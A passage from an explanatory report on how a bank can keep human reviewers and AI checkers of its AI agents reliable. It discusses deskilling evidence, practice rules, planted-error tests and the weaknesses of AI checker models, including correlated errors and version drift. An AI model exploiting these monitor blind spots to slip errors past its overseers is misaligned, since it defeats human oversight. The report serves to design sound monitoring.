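Retraining that starts after a change therefore finishes too late for that change, although it may finish in time for the next one. The 1.372 refers to skill at a particular task, so hiring 37% more people would not necessarily provide it. The bank needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to qualify, if manual checking during the interruption maintains skills, or if it can bring in qualified help. It needs no reserve for a decision it can safely postpone.

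### Evidence from colonoscopy

Evidence that people lose checking skill in this way is limited, and the most direct comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

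The study was observational, so the fall could have other causes. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe their work as a way of generating hypotheses.

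A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

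Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss might fade once people work unaided again. Pedersen and colleagues also counted polyps by size, a less established measure than adenomas, and their trial could have missed a modest decline. The bank's situation is closer to the Polish one, because its reviewers would still be used to the checker on the day it failed.

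In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other useful parts of the examination. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They propose scheduled periods of work with the AI system switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

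### Rules that require practice

Some industries already require workers to have practised recently. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responses to events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator where necessary.

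The rule for airline pilots is simpler: the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section requires them to have made three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly within the previous 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who hasn't done them must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

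Such rules are easy to audit, but practising a task doesn't guarantee doing it well, and a rule may count the wrong task. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation did not reinforce their manual skills. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, government auditors found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

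The bank could combine the useful parts of these rules. Each reviewer might judge at least 40 replay differences a quarter without seeing the software's verdict, take an annual test on unfamiliar cases, and work under supervision after a long absence. The figure of 40 is invented, and the bank should adjust it based on how many errors reviewers find in the test.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

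Real regressions may be too rare to test the people who check for them, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among cases that people have already verified. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how to make such errors plausible. To test AI reviewers, the researchers altered manuscripts so that one statement contradicted another, for example by changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results. For a refund, the bank could alter the purchase date in the agent's explanation but leave the order record unchanged.

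The test has to count false alarms as well as misses. The retailer's earlier standard, catching at least 27 of 30 planted mistakes, would pass someone who rejected every refund. A standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose one reviewer catches 27 of 30 errors but rejects 40% of correct refunds, while another catches 23 and rejects 5%. The first has a d′ of about 1.5 and the second about 2.4, so the second is better at telling errors from correct work, although only the first meets the retailer's standard. The bank could ask the second to flag doubtful cases more readily.

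In Gan and Gan's model, d′ squared is the total evidence E, which lets an organisation separate people's contribution from the checker's. With the intermediate checker, people alone score 2.71 and the checker alone scores 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. A lower combined score means the two rely on overlapping evidence, or people don't use the checker well, perhaps because they accept its verdicts without thinking.

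With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 at the skill level in this example. That is precise enough to detect a serious shortage of skill but not the loss from a single period without practice. At 15 minutes a case, the test also takes each reviewer 50 hours. The bank would have to spread it over a year or combine several reviewers' results, and combining them could hide a reviewer who performs badly.

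Test conditions should match ordinary work. If reviewers usually have eight minutes for each difference, a test that allows 15 will overstate what they catch. Reviewers may also be more alert in an announced test where half the cases are wrong, so it is better to plant a few wrong cases in the normal queue, as the retailer does, and remove them before they take effect. To test whether a reviewer can stop a payment, the bank can run a drill that ends only when the reviewer has stopped a simulated one. A good result covers only the types of error that someone thought to plant.

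### AI systems as checkers

An AI checker can read every replayed case overnight, but how much capacity it adds depends on which errors it finds. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 2024 test in which five evaluator models were given 2,400 answers that researchers had deliberately made worse. On average, the models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Today's models are much stronger, so that rate is probably out of date. The survey *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes more specific weaknesses. In one setting, elaborately written wrong answers raised the rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%. In another study, reasoning models' reported confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were correct.

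A checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent adds much less than its accuracy suggests. If an agent and a checker each overlook 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both, but if they overlook the same errors, 10% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that models from one family are likely to overlook mostly the same errors, because they share training data and design.

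Choosing another supplier helps less than one might expect, because different suppliers' models often make similar errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Random choices among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three suppliers' models made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of their error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent.

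A different kind of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised decision models grade work against written criteria. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human graders also disagreed sometimes.

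When two models make the same error, it is hard to notice because it looks like agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that measuring shared errors usually requires correct answers, which are missing in the live situations where oversight matters most. The paper trains a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims they both accept by how likely each is to be a shared error. A bank that rents its models can't see that activity, so it depends on its random audits of the differences that the software clears.

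The bank can also give the checker evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A checker that reads only the agent's explanation may accept it for the same reason the agent did. A checker that also has the order record, the written policy and a reference answer can find a wrong date by comparing the explanation with them. An ordinary program could make many of these comparisons without a language model's misreadings, though it would still be wrong if the order record was wrong.

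### When the checker itself changes

An AI checker is also a configured system, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The updated Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different explanation for each. The group it ranked in the top 30% changed by 59%, but rerunning the same version also changed much of that group, so the update itself added only about 14 percentage points. An updated Qwen model became more lenient, contrary to a common assumption that newer models are stricter.

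Zhang and Yang propose testing a new checker on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. This takes about 200 model calls, and the result determines what to do:

| Result on the fixed set | Response |
|---|---|
| Most items get the same score, or good and bad work score alike | Don't use the new version |
| The ranking changes more than it does between runs of one version | Rescore past work, or keep the old version |
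| Scores move up or down but the ranking holds | Adjust the pass mark or the scale |

Their thresholds are a proposal. A fixed set of items can also understate how much a new model version changes the results. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions put 12.5% of the items in the fixed set on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% in a larger pool. Adjusting the scale reduced the disagreement in the pool to 19%.

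A small check can detect a large shift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 AI models as essay graders and found that all five version changes altered how severely the models marked, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Grading each essay several times made a model's scores more consistent but no closer to human scores.

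A checker can also change while its model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change in policy by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt. If the bank's agents suddenly receive lower scores, either the agents or the checker may have changed. Having the checker rescore old cases whose answers people have already settled helps show which, because the agents' work on those cases stays the same. The bank should therefore keep a configuration record for its checker and re-approve the checker after a material change, as it does for an agent.

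The bank cannot use the checker while it is being re-approved, which may be when the bank needs it most. Without the checker, people would need about 130 hours a month to judge the differences it normally clears, more than the reviewers have for all their work. If the agents and the checker run on the same supplier's model, one update can change them all at once. The bank can reduce that risk by running the checker on an open-weight model that it hosts itself, and by changing the checker only in a month when the agents stay the same.
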